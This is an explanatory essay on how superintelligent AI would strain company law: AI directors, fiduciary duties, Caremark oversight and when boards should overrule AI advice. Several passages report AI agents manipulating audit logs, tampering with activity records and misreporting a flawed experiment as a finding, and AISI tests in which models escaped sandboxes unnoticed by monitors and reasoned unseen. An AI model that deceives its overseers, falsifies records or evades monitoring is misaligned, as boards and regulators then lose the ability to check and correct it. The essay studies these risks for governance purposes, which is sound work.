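# Superintelligence, corporate governance and the law: long-term problems for regulators

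## Superintelligence, companies and legal persons: the basic ideas

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms human beings at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research and running organisations. Although nobody has publicly shown that such a system exists, legal scholars and, more recently, some legislators have begun to ask how it would affect company law, the rules on who pays for harm, and the legal idea of a "person". All three are built around human decision-makers. Companies have directors, courts usually look for someone who was careless before awarding damages, and the threat of prison deters only someone who wants to avoid it.

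### Superintelligence, AGI and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. For example, a system that receives the instruction "find us a cheaper supplier", and then searches, negotiates and places the order, is an agent, while a chatbot that drafts an email on request hardly is. Such agents are already on sale. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, gives the example of Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic that carries out software engineering tasks on its own.

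Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level of ability, and superintelligence is a higher one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University, uses "superintelligence" for agents that generally outperform humans in both cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with a vast number of models working together for weeks at a time without supervision.

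People draw the border between AGI and superintelligence in different places, but the difference in capability matters for company law. If an AI system ran a business about as well as a good human manager, the other managers could still spot its mistakes, whereas they might not be able to spot those of a superintelligent system.

Since the autumn of 2026 the word has also had a much looser official meaning. On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". A week earlier he had told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, observed that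 the president was rebranding AI with an existing term of art.

Section 3 of the order, which appears in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new name, "Super Intelligence", the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, including an ordinary spam filter. The law firm Arnold & Porter advised in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties.

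It may matter later because it gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. Trump has also announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of listed companies, will make the term compulsory. A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Companies use the word too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes his firm as a superintelligence research company, which refers to an ambition rather than a product. So a company report or federal document from late 2026 may use "superintelligence" to mean any AI, while legal scholars such as Kolt use it to mean a system that could outthink the people in charge of it.

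### Where things stand in December 2026

Today's AI agents are very strong at some tasks and unreliable at others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. But Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from OpenAI and Google in which AI manages only much shorter tasks in everyday work inside the companies than the benchmarks suggest.

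Opinions about what comes next differ widely. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. By that he means the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported hardly any further change.

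Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes a passage from November in which all the update's forecasters said that AI able to take over AI research would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are at the other end. Kolt cites their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, among the challenges to the feasibility of AGI. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to take decades, because people and organisations adopt a new technology much more slowly than inventors improve it.

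The gap exists partly because the AI Futures Project forecasts what AI will be able to do, while the essay is mostly about how fast AI will change the economy. Another reason is that the essay dates from April 2025, long before the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, largely because of AI's own help. That estimate influenced the AI Futures Project's November forecast more than any other single factor, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

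Naam disputes the measurements behind such forecasts. He argues that forecasters rely on tidy benchmark tasks, and that OpenAI's data on real work inside the company show much slower growth between June and October than the forecasts imply. Mowshowitz is alarmed by the pace but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half.

Superintelligence is still theoretical in law. No court has dealt with one, and informed people disagree about whether it will come next year, much later or never. Kolt accepts that there are compelling reasons to doubt that anyone can or should build it, but thinks it prudent to consider the consequences. Lawmakers have practical reasons to agree. If the shortest forecasts are right, a legislature that sits once a year has one session left before superintelligence arrives, perhaps two. They also face pressure from voters. More than half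 of respondents to an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. And today's AI agents already raise some of the legal questions. In Delaware, for example, a 2026 draft bill would create a type of company managed by an AI agent.

### How a company works

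A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings are natural persons and have this status from birth. All other legal persons are juristic persons, which get the status from a statute, a registry or a court. Companies are the most familiar example, but others include states, certain temple deities in India and the Whanganui River in New Zealand. A legal person therefore need not think or even be alive, which is one reason some scholars debate whether AI systems could be legal persons.

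Suppose three friends set up a company to bake bread. Once it is registered, the law treats it as a person separate from them. It owns the ovens, signs the lease and employs the bakers, and it continues to exist if one of the friends dies. Lawyers call this separate legal personality.

Now suppose the business fails owing $2 million, with only $300,000 left in it. Under limited liability, the creditors share the $300,000 and the friends lose what they put in, but nobody can make them pay the rest from their own savings. This leaves part of the risk with creditors and anyone the company injures, which encourages people to invest in businesses they cannot watch every day. However, a bank may insist on a personal guarantee, and a court may "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the owners liable for its debts if they have abused the company form. Anyone who personally commits a wrong also remains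 liable for it.

A corporation's owners, called shareholders, elect a board of directors, which has final authority over the business. The board appoints managers to run it from day to day, and the managers hire everyone else. The limited liability company, or LLC, is a more flexible American form. Its owners are called members, and it needs no board. The members may run it themselves or hand it to a manager on terms they write into an agreement.

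Whichever form the friends choose, somebody may end up in charge of other people's money. Directors and managers therefore owe fiduciary duties, mainly care and loyalty. A director can breach the duty of care by signing the accounts without reading them, and the duty of loyalty by having the company buy flour from her brother at twice the market price. In either case, a court may order her to compensate the company.

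### Contract, tort and crime

The law has three main ways to hold a person responsible when something goes wrong. Contract liability arises when someone breaks a promise, and the remedy is usually money. Tort liability covers wrongful harm, including harm to people who have no agreement with the wrongdoer, such as a cyclist knocked down by a bakery van. The victim must usually prove negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, but for some activities liability is strict and the victim need not prove fault. An employer is generally liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work. Criminal liability is to the state and can lead to prison. For most serious offences, the prosecutor must prove a guilty mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness.

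Kolt describes a start-up that involves contract, tort and criminal law. The founder engages a team of AI agents, gives them initial instructions and then leaves them alone. One agent scrapes websites for market data, perhaps against their terms of service, which may be a breach of contract. Another searches patent databases for ideas for a prototype. If it copies a protected invention, the inventor has a civil claim much like one in tort. A third writes glowing revenue forecasts for investors. If the forecasts are false, the investors may sue for fraud and prosecutors may investigate.

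Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. Suing the founder is also difficult, since she neither did these things nor asked for them. Kolt calls such agents "de facto subjects of law" because their actions either comply with the law or break it, even though the law does not recognise them as persons. Legislators in California and New York have already had to deal with this problem. Their statutes on the most advanced AI models both refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft *if a human had committed it*.

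### The human being behind the company

That conditional clause reveals an assumption that runs through both company law and liability law. They assume that behind every act is a human being who decided on it, whom a court can find and the prospect of a penalty can deter. Medieval church lawyers stated a version of this openly. They held that a monastery could own property apart from its monks, but that it had no soul and so could do no wrong. The blame fell on the people who acted within it. Modern courts do hold companies themselves liable, even for crimes, but they mostly base the company's fault on what its people did and knew.

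A superintelligent system would strain this assumption because the system would be hard for people to check, its operators could copy it, and it might not respond to punishment.

Some results are easier to check than others. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17.4 million lines, far more than anyone could read carefully, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so no one had to take it on trust. No such checker exists for advice to buy a competitor or close a factory. The reasons may be too many to follow, and the results may take years to show. If a director signs off on advice she cannot assess, it is doubtful that she has decided anything.

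It is harder to say who acted when the actor is an AI system rather than a human manager, because the system is a set of files that can be copied. An operator with enough computers can run thousands of copies at once, each with its own tasks and its own record of events. If one copy defrauds a customer, deleting it leaves the others running with whatever disposition led to the fraud. A single flaw can also produce the same error in thousands of businesses within hours. Someone may also run a copy in a place that neither the developer nor a court knows about.

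Punishment is the least certain of the three. A fine takes property, and AI systems today own none. Prison takes years from a person's limited life, but a system that its operator can pause and restart may lose nothing by waiting. Whether such a system would act to avoid a penalty depends on the goals it acquired in training, which outsiders cannot directly observe. A system that estimates risks better than people do and pursues its goals consistently might even respond to a well-designed penalty more reliably than a person who is sure of not getting caught, but nobody can test this until such a system exists. A court could order a developer to retrain a system or switch it off, but such an order is addressed to a human being or a company, and it works only while one of them still controls the system.

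## Whether an AI system may direct a company

In most countries an AI system cannot be a company director, because the law requires directors to be human beings or at least legal persons. But directing a company means deciding what it will do, and a board can let an AI system make nearly all of those decisions without appointing it as a director.

### Five roles for an AI system

The bakery company can use an AI system as a tool, for example to predict bread sales on a wet Monday. Legal authority stays with the humans because a manager asks the question and decides what to do with the answer, though the manager has less reason to check the tool as it gets better.

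As an adviser, the system recommends a course of action, such as opening a second shop, but the directors still vote on it. As the system's record improves, they will find fewer good reasons to reject its advice.

A board might let an AI system act as its delegate, for example by ordering flour and changing prices within a weekly budget without asking anyone first. The authority still belongs to the board, which can withdraw the delegation. But a better system will probably get a bigger budget, and the directors will learn of more decisions only after they are made.

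An adviser becomes a de facto director when the board follows all its advice as a matter of course. The directors still hold all the legal authority but no longer use it. This becomes more likely as the adviser improves, because always agreeing with a very good adviser is a sensible policy.

Finally, a company might appoint the system to its board as a voting member. Only then would the system itself hold legal authority. On a board of eight, its vote may matter little at first, but if the other seven directors come to trust the system, it effectively controls the board.

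*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2024) describes a similar progression from tool to "serf" to manager. As a tool or serf, AI is the firm's property, like an oven. As a manager, it would need to be a legal person. Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, thinks making AI a legal person is desirable only if it creates more value than keeping AI as property.

### Who may be a director

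In 2022, 68% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, were incorporated in Delaware, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of "1 or more members, each of whom shall be a natural person". Only directors may sit on the board's committees. Section 142, which covers officers such as a chief executive, has no natural-person requirement, although it refers to the holder of an office as a "person".

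Under section 141(a), a board manages the business or directs its management unless the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, provides otherwise. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) point out in *Self-Driving Corporations?* that, on one reading, a company could use this exception to do without a board. But the board's powers would then pass to "such person or persons" as the certificate names, and an AI system is not legally a person. A close corporation, a type of company with few shareholders, may also have no directors, but its shareholders then take on all the liabilities of directors, under section 351 in Justia's *2020 Delaware Code* (2020).

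In the United Kingdom, section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a company to have "at least one director who is a natural person". The other directors may be companies, according to the Act's official explanatory note, but each must be a legal person of some kind, which excludes an AI system. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule, section 156A, under which nobody may become a director "unless the person is a natural person". It allows ministers to make exceptions, and as of August 2026 it was in force only "for specified purposes".

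Germany, a civil-law country, bars AI systems from directing stock corporations and private limited companies. "Solely a natural person having legal capacity without any restrictions" may join the management board of a stock corporation, in LawEuro's English translation. Under *§ 6 Directors*, "Only a natural person of full legal capacity may be a director" of a GmbH, the private limited company. The Cayman Islands did not require any human directors when Armour and Eidenmüller wrote, but an AI system would presumably still be ineligible there because it lacks legal personality.

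Rhee notes that American law requires corporations to be headed by natural persons but lets any legal person manage a noncorporate firm, such as an LLC. So a corporation can manage an LLC, and that corporation's human directors can adopt every decision an AI system makes. The system itself cannot be the manager unless the law changes. Delaware's draft bill would allow AI managers for one new type of company, while some other states' bills would explicitly bar AI from holding company office. Rhee would permit AI managers only in private, noncorporate firms, because corporations can do more damage to the rest of society.

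Some lawyers objected to the rule that directors must be natural persons for reasons unrelated to AI. Stephen Bainbridge argued on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) that it stops companies from experimenting with specialist service firms as their boards. The usual case for human directors rests on transparency and accountability. Armour and Eidenmüller, both law professors at Oxford, call it weak and note that most legal systems already let a company act as the general partner in a partnership. But they think that if AI could run companies, the rule would gain a new purpose, which is to ensure that a human was responsible for oversight.

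### AI systems in real boardrooms

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. The press reported that VITAL would vote on investments, but Armour and Eidenmüller note that in law it was only an observer. Moeslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* reports that VITAL's creator, Dmitry Kaminskiy, expected AI to take over most duties in typical corporations within five to ten years.

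The Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC chose a more careful title for its AI system, Aiden Insight. In February 2024 it created the post of non-voting board observer for the system, the Abu Dhabi Media Office announced. Its tasks included risk assessment and compliance monitoring, according to Fortune (2024). It attended its first board meeting on 6 May 2024, and in a press release IHC (2024) credited it with helping the board make well-informed decisions. IHC's chairman also controls G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, so the appointment was good advertising as well. A second version of the system attended the meeting on the first-quarter results for 2025, still as an observer, according to Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* (2025).

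*First in the Region* (2025), published on 2 October by Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented a system called SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the fund's board with voting rights. The fund trained SKAI on board documents going back to 2008, and its *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as a member from 26 September 2025. The stock exchange, KASE, also appears to count SKAI as a member. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) reported six members just before SKAI joined. In December, after one more human had joined, KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) reported "eight people".

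SKAI has a vote, at least on paper, but the vote probably doesn't matter much. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board. At SKAI's first meeting, its recorded contribution was figures showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. The official account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), does not mention SKAI voting on anything. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a 2026 draft listing document for the fund's railway company, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis".

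The fund's rules do not fit SKAI well either. The announcement called it independent, but the four independent directors on the board list are all human. A director with a conflict of interest must declare it and abstain. SKAI runs on computers belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies, and it is unclear who would declare this on SKAI's behalf.

### The case for AI directors

The case for AI directors rests on the premises that they would make better decisions, have no interests of their own, and never stop paying attention.

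Armour and Eidenmüller argue that if algorithms outperform human directors, keeping the humans is inefficient, and competition will at some point force companies to replace them. In 2020 they thought the AI of the time was unsuited to most boardroom questions, because these arise rarely and differ from firm to firm, leaving too few examples to train on. That objection is weaker now, because newer models learn from very broad data and can handle problems unlike any in a company's records.

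Accountability is a more durable objection. Fiduciary duties assume that people can examine how directors reached a decision, and *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that an AI "black box" makes it impossible to judge whether they acted responsibly. If a system makes better decisions, the board can take its advice without giving it a vote. Human directors will sometimes be wrong to overrule the system, but preventing this would also stop them from overruling it when it is wrong.

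The duty of loyalty addresses the risk that managers may enrich themselves at the company's expense. Armour and Eidenmüller expected automation to reduce this problem, since algorithms pursue set goals "precisely and thoroughly". That was a fair description of the narrow systems of 2020, but it fits today's agents less well. Fasken refers to recent incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions, manipulated audit logs and coordinated through a shared message board. The people who build and configure a system also have interests, and a supplier could tilt the system's recommendations towards its own products.

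The law can also make use of directors' self-interest. Critics of AI-run companies, whose arguments Fasken summarises, point out that human directors have consciences and worry about their reputations, their jobs and criminal liability.

An AI system could clearly pay constant attention to a company. Samruk-Kazyna's board met 21 times in 2025 and considered 79 matters, whereas a system could read every invoice on the day it arrived. But a system doesn't need a board vote to do this, and IHC gave its AI observer monitoring tasks without giving it a vote. Human directors may also monitor the company less closely if they know a system is always doing so, although they still have a legal duty to oversee it.

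### Who sets the goal

Even if AI directors were better than human ones, disinterested and always attentive, someone would have to decide what goal they should pursue. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that once algorithms run companies, the central problem of company law will move from restraining self-interested managers to choosing that goal.

Current law leaves companies' goals vague. German directors must act in the "best interests of the company". British directors must "promote the success of the company" for its members while having regard to employees, suppliers, the environment and other factors, which the law does not weight. Human directors fill the gaps with their own judgment, case by case. With an algorithm, Armour and Eidenmüller expect that people could and should settle much of this beforehand, including how much the share price counts, over what period, and what happens when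 two goals conflict. Algorithms pursue goals rigidly, so a badly chosen goal does more damage. They ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly for a short-term rise in its share price.

Armour and Eidenmüller expect the problem to arise first in what they call self-driving subsidiaries. A taxi firm might put each driverless car into its own small company, with an algorithm taking the bookings and sending the bills. The parent company's human directors choose the goal, and its investors can hold them to account for that choice. An independent self-driving corporation has no parent company, so they suggest that the law define a "corridor" of permissible goals. The founders would have to declare that the company's algorithm stayed within this corridor, and a company that strayed outside it would have to close.

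Someone can now instruct a language model to "promote the success of the company" and it will fill in the gaps, so the goal need not be exact. But when the system then chooses a new factory over a dividend, it is making a choice between people's interests that British law leaves to the directors' good faith. Somebody still has to authorise it to make such choices, and be able to notice and correct them.

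### Two years without a refusal

Suppose a board has met every month for two years and approved all 200 of an AI system's recommendations. The record alone does not show whether the system is an adviser or a de facto director, because a careful board with an excellent adviser might have done the same.

Board minutes would help show whether the directors or the AI system made a decision. They might record directors asking for alternatives, sending a proposal back or paying for a second opinion, or they might show that the system wrote the agenda and that staff began work before the vote. A director who can explain why the company bought a competitor, and what would have changed her mind, took part in the decision, but if she can say only that the system is usually right, the system made it. The board could also test whether its directors catch mistakes by having someone slip in a recommendation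 with a known flaw.

In Delaware an AI system cannot be a director, so the directors would keep their titles and cast the votes even if a system directed the company in practice. British directors have a specific duty to "exercise independent judgment", and a board that approved everything unread would breach it even if the results were excellent. In Germany the management board must run the company "unter eigener Verantwortung" (on its own responsibility), according to the German text reproduced by ZAAR, a labour-law institute in Munich.

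Under British law, someone whose instructions a board habitually follows is also a shadow director, and owes a director's duties as far as they can apply. An AI system cannot be a shadow director, but the company that supplies it perhaps could be, if that company controlled what the system recommended. The supplier would probably reply that it had only given professional advice, which the definition excludes.

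These tests would start to fail with a superintelligent system. The directors might miss its mistakes, and any reasons they gave in their own words would be a simplified version that the system had supplied. They could still judge the goal they had set, the limits on what the system may do without asking, and whether to keep using it.

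## Directors' duties when the AI knows more than the board

As long as directors must be human, a board advised by a superintelligent system will understand the business less well than its adviser does. Company law already has rules for this, because most directors know less than the managers, lawyers and bankers who brief them. Delaware's rules are the most influential in the United States, and its judges and legislators wrote them with human advisers in mind.

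### Care and the business judgment rule

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. *The Delaware Way*, an official Delaware guide to the state's company law, says they need to look only at information that is material to the decision, but should "review the information critically and not accept it blindly". If a shareholder sues, the court will generally consider how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice.

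Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a board's decision, even one that ends in disaster, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted in good faith and with due care. A plaintiff who alleges carelessness must therefore prove gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would have done. Even then, the plaintiff may recover no damages, because section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company's charter free directors from paying for breaches of the duty of care.

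Suppose the bakery has grown into a chain of 300 shops, and its board asks an AI system whether to buy a rival. The system recommends the purchase based on a forecast with thousands of variables. The directors read a 20-page summary, question the system for two hours, ask for a worst case and vote yes. The purchase then ruins the company. A plaintiff would almost certainly lose, because the directors did everything a court looks for. Yet the summary might have left out the flaw in the forecast without anyone on the board knowing. Careful procedure is fair evidence that directors understood a decision when their adviser is human, but it is much weaker evidence when the adviser can produce a convincing answer to any question they think of.

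The duty of care may also give boards a reason to consult AI. If a system's forecasts are clearly better than anyone else's, they are material information, and a board that refuses to look at them is less well informed than it could be. It would probably be a long time before a court called that refusal gross negligence.

### Relying on an expert that is not a person

Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers advice from "any other person", if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care. To overcome this defence, a plaintiff has to show, for example, that the directors relied in bad faith or had no good reason to trust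 the expert. Uebler (2020), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware’s General Corporation Law*, argues that the defence should be open even to directors with a personal interest in the decision. On that reading, a director who owned shares in the AI's supplier could use it too, provided her reliance was reasonable and in good faith.

An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a person, so it is not clear that directors can legally rely on its advice. They could try to do so indirectly. If the finance chief presents the system's forecast as her own report, they are relying on an officer. If the supplier presents it, they are relying on a company, which is a legal person. A ledger that the system keeps might also count as a company record. All of these readings are plausible and untested. Relying on the finance chief makes the least practical sense, since she may understand the forecast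 no better than the directors do, and a director who knew that would struggle to show good faith.

A board that falls outside section 141(e) loses a defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove gross negligence. The legislature could extend the section to AI systems with a short amendment, although it would have to explain what selecting one "with reasonable care" means. Directors can judge a human expert by her qualifications, her past work and what she stands to lose. For an AI system they would have test results and a record on similar tasks, which are less useful when the question is new.

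### The duty to keep watch

Directors can also be liable for harm they never noticed. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to install "a corporate system of espionage" to uncover wrongdoing unless they had cause for suspicion. The Delaware Court of Chancery read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose staff had allegedly broken a federal law against paying for patient referrals. The court said a board must make sure the company has a reporting system that brings the board the right information in time.

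Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A plaintiff must prove that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either is bad faith and breaches the duty of loyalty, so the company's charter cannot excuse it. The shareholders in that case lost. Their bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, but they conceded that no warning signs had reached the directors.

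In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder proceed with a Caremark claim, which alleges that directors failed in their duty of oversight. After a lethal listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, the shareholder used the company's books and records to argue that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The court called food safety "mission critical" to the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019). Blue Bell's managers had nominally followed federal food regulations, but this did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety, as Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019) explains. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019)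 notes that a Caremark claim is still "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

Suppose an AI system runs food safety for the bakery chain. It reads the fridge sensors, schedules the cleaning and decides when to stop a production line. After *Marchand*, the board needs its own regular reports on whether this works, and assurances from management or a certificate from the supplier are not enough. But if the same system writes those reports, the board has only the system's own account of its performance. The Caremark court let boards assume that employees are honest unless there are grounds to suspect deception. This assumption probably should not extend to AI agents. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents tried to tamper with the records of their own activity, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article.

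Liability also requires that the directors consciously disregarded a duty or a warning, and they cannot consciously disregard a warning they do not recognise. So the less a board understands its AI system, the harder it is to hold the board liable for failing to watch it. A plaintiff's best reply might be that the directors knew they could not follow the system, so putting it in charge of a mission-critical task without any outside check was a conscious choice.

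### The override dilemma

These rules shield a careful board whether it follows its AI system or overrules it, so they give directors little help in choosing.

Suppose the system is right in 95% of yes-or-no decisions, the board on its own judgment is right in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 200 decisions, the system would make 10 mistakes, and the board would spot 8 of them. But the board would also disagree with the system 38 times when the system was right. The company would end up with 40 wrong decisions if the board overruled the system at every disagreement and 10 if it never did, though in that case the board's review would make no difference to the results.

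In this example the board is right in 8 of 46 disagreements, or 17%. If the system's accuracy rises to 99%, the board is right in only about 4% of disagreements. Even sensible directors could then do harm nearly every time they overruled the system.

Overruling the system can still make sense if a mistake would cost far more than a missed opportunity. With odds of 8 to 38, the possible loss has to be nearly five times the possible gain. The board might turn down a takeover that could bankrupt the company, even though the system is probably right to recommend it, but never overrule the system on the price of rolls. However, the directors would need a reliable estimate of the possible loss, and they would probably ask the system for it.

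The example also assumes that the system's mistakes are random. If the system's goals differed from the company's, its worst recommendations might look best to the board, and the directors would then catch fewer than 8 of the 10.

### Whether people can still check the work

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks of the kind its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results against the requirements it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2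 Astra, met the employee standard.

Specialists, at least, can still find mistakes in the work of the strongest public models when they can see all of it. Directors are in a worse position. In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too small a text allowance, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch's staff recognised that the set-up was faulty, but a director who received only the finding would have had no reason to doubt it.

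Mistakes may also become harder to see as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes tests on office projects that would take people several weeks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. Someone reading a summary cannot do that.

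Detecting misconduct is a separate problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the term "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026) for the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another AI, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In May 2026 AISI warned that this kind of oversight was likely to erode. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

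AISI tested how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. If a system can do more of its reasoning unseen, a reviewer has less of that reasoning to read.

In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The newest model AISI tested, whose developer it did not name, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its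 attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

The better results should not reassure boards much, because AISI's monitor looked at everything the agent did, while a board hears about a few of the agent's decisions each month.

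### What a board could do about it

A board could improve its procedure by requiring the system to present alternatives and give reasons, and by asking one director to argue the other side. It could also record its own forecasts next to the system's and compare them a year later, which would give it real figures for the override calculation. Or it could occasionally pay a professional to do the same job and compare the results, which is how human judges assess AI on freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These methods work for frequent decisions with quick results, as long as the human's work is good enough to be a useful comparison. They are of little use for a takeover the company will attempt only once. And because courts look at procedure, such checks might protect the directors from liability without protecting the company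 from a bad decision.

The board could also pay for a second AI system, from a different supplier, to look for faults in the first one's advice. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that using one frontier agent to monitor another is already typical. But the second system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and it may not. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move*, a vendor's account of its own tests, reports that when models from two laboratories failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. If the two systems disagree, the directors have to choose between two arguments they cannot follow, though they can at least treat the disagreement as a reason to wait.

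A board can limit what it delegates to an AI system even if no one understands the system. Delaware law already limits what a board may delegate to its own committees, which cannot, for example, change the company's bylaws. A company could similarly bar its AI system from approving mergers, borrowing above a fixed sum or changing its own instructions. But the directors would still rely on the system's advice when making those decisions themselves. The system's smaller decisions can also settle a large one in advance. If it has signed supply contracts with the same partner for two years, the board's vote on merging with that partner may be a formality. Rivals with looser limits may also move faster, and shareholders will then ask why the board is holding the company back.

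Finally, the board could prefer decisions it can reverse, such as opening five trial shops before committing to fifty. It then needs only to notice a failure, which is easier than predicting one. The company would also have to keep enough staff to run the business without the system, and after several years without trouble the directors will be tempted to save that yearly expense. Some decisions, such as completing a takeover or releasing a trade secret, cannot be reversed, and slow harm may go unnoticed until it is too late to undo.

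### Managers who serve themselves

Economists call the conflict between a company's owners and the people who run it the agency problem. Suppose a disloyal act would bring a manager a private gain *b* and cost the company a loss *L*. The manager receives a share *s* of the company's profits, has a probability *p* of getting caught, and would then lose something worth *P*, such as her job and good name. If she cares only about money, she stays loyal when

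*sL* + *pP* > *b*

Say a supplier offers the bakery's manager a secret commission of $50,000 for a contract that overcharges the company by $200,000. She receives 1% of profits, so the contract costs her $2,000. Getting caught would cost her $400,000. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, her expected loss is $42,000 and she takes the money. At 15%, it is $62,000 and she refuses.

Pay, dismissal and reputation all work through *s* and *P*. An AI system owns no property, so a share of the profits gives it no incentive unless its goals make it value one. The nearest replacement for pay is the system's goal. A system that really pursues the company's interests needs no bonus, but training may produce a goal that only resembles the intended one, and then nobody outside the system can tell how large *b* is. The company can pay the supplier by results, which gives the supplier's staff a reason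 to get the goal right.

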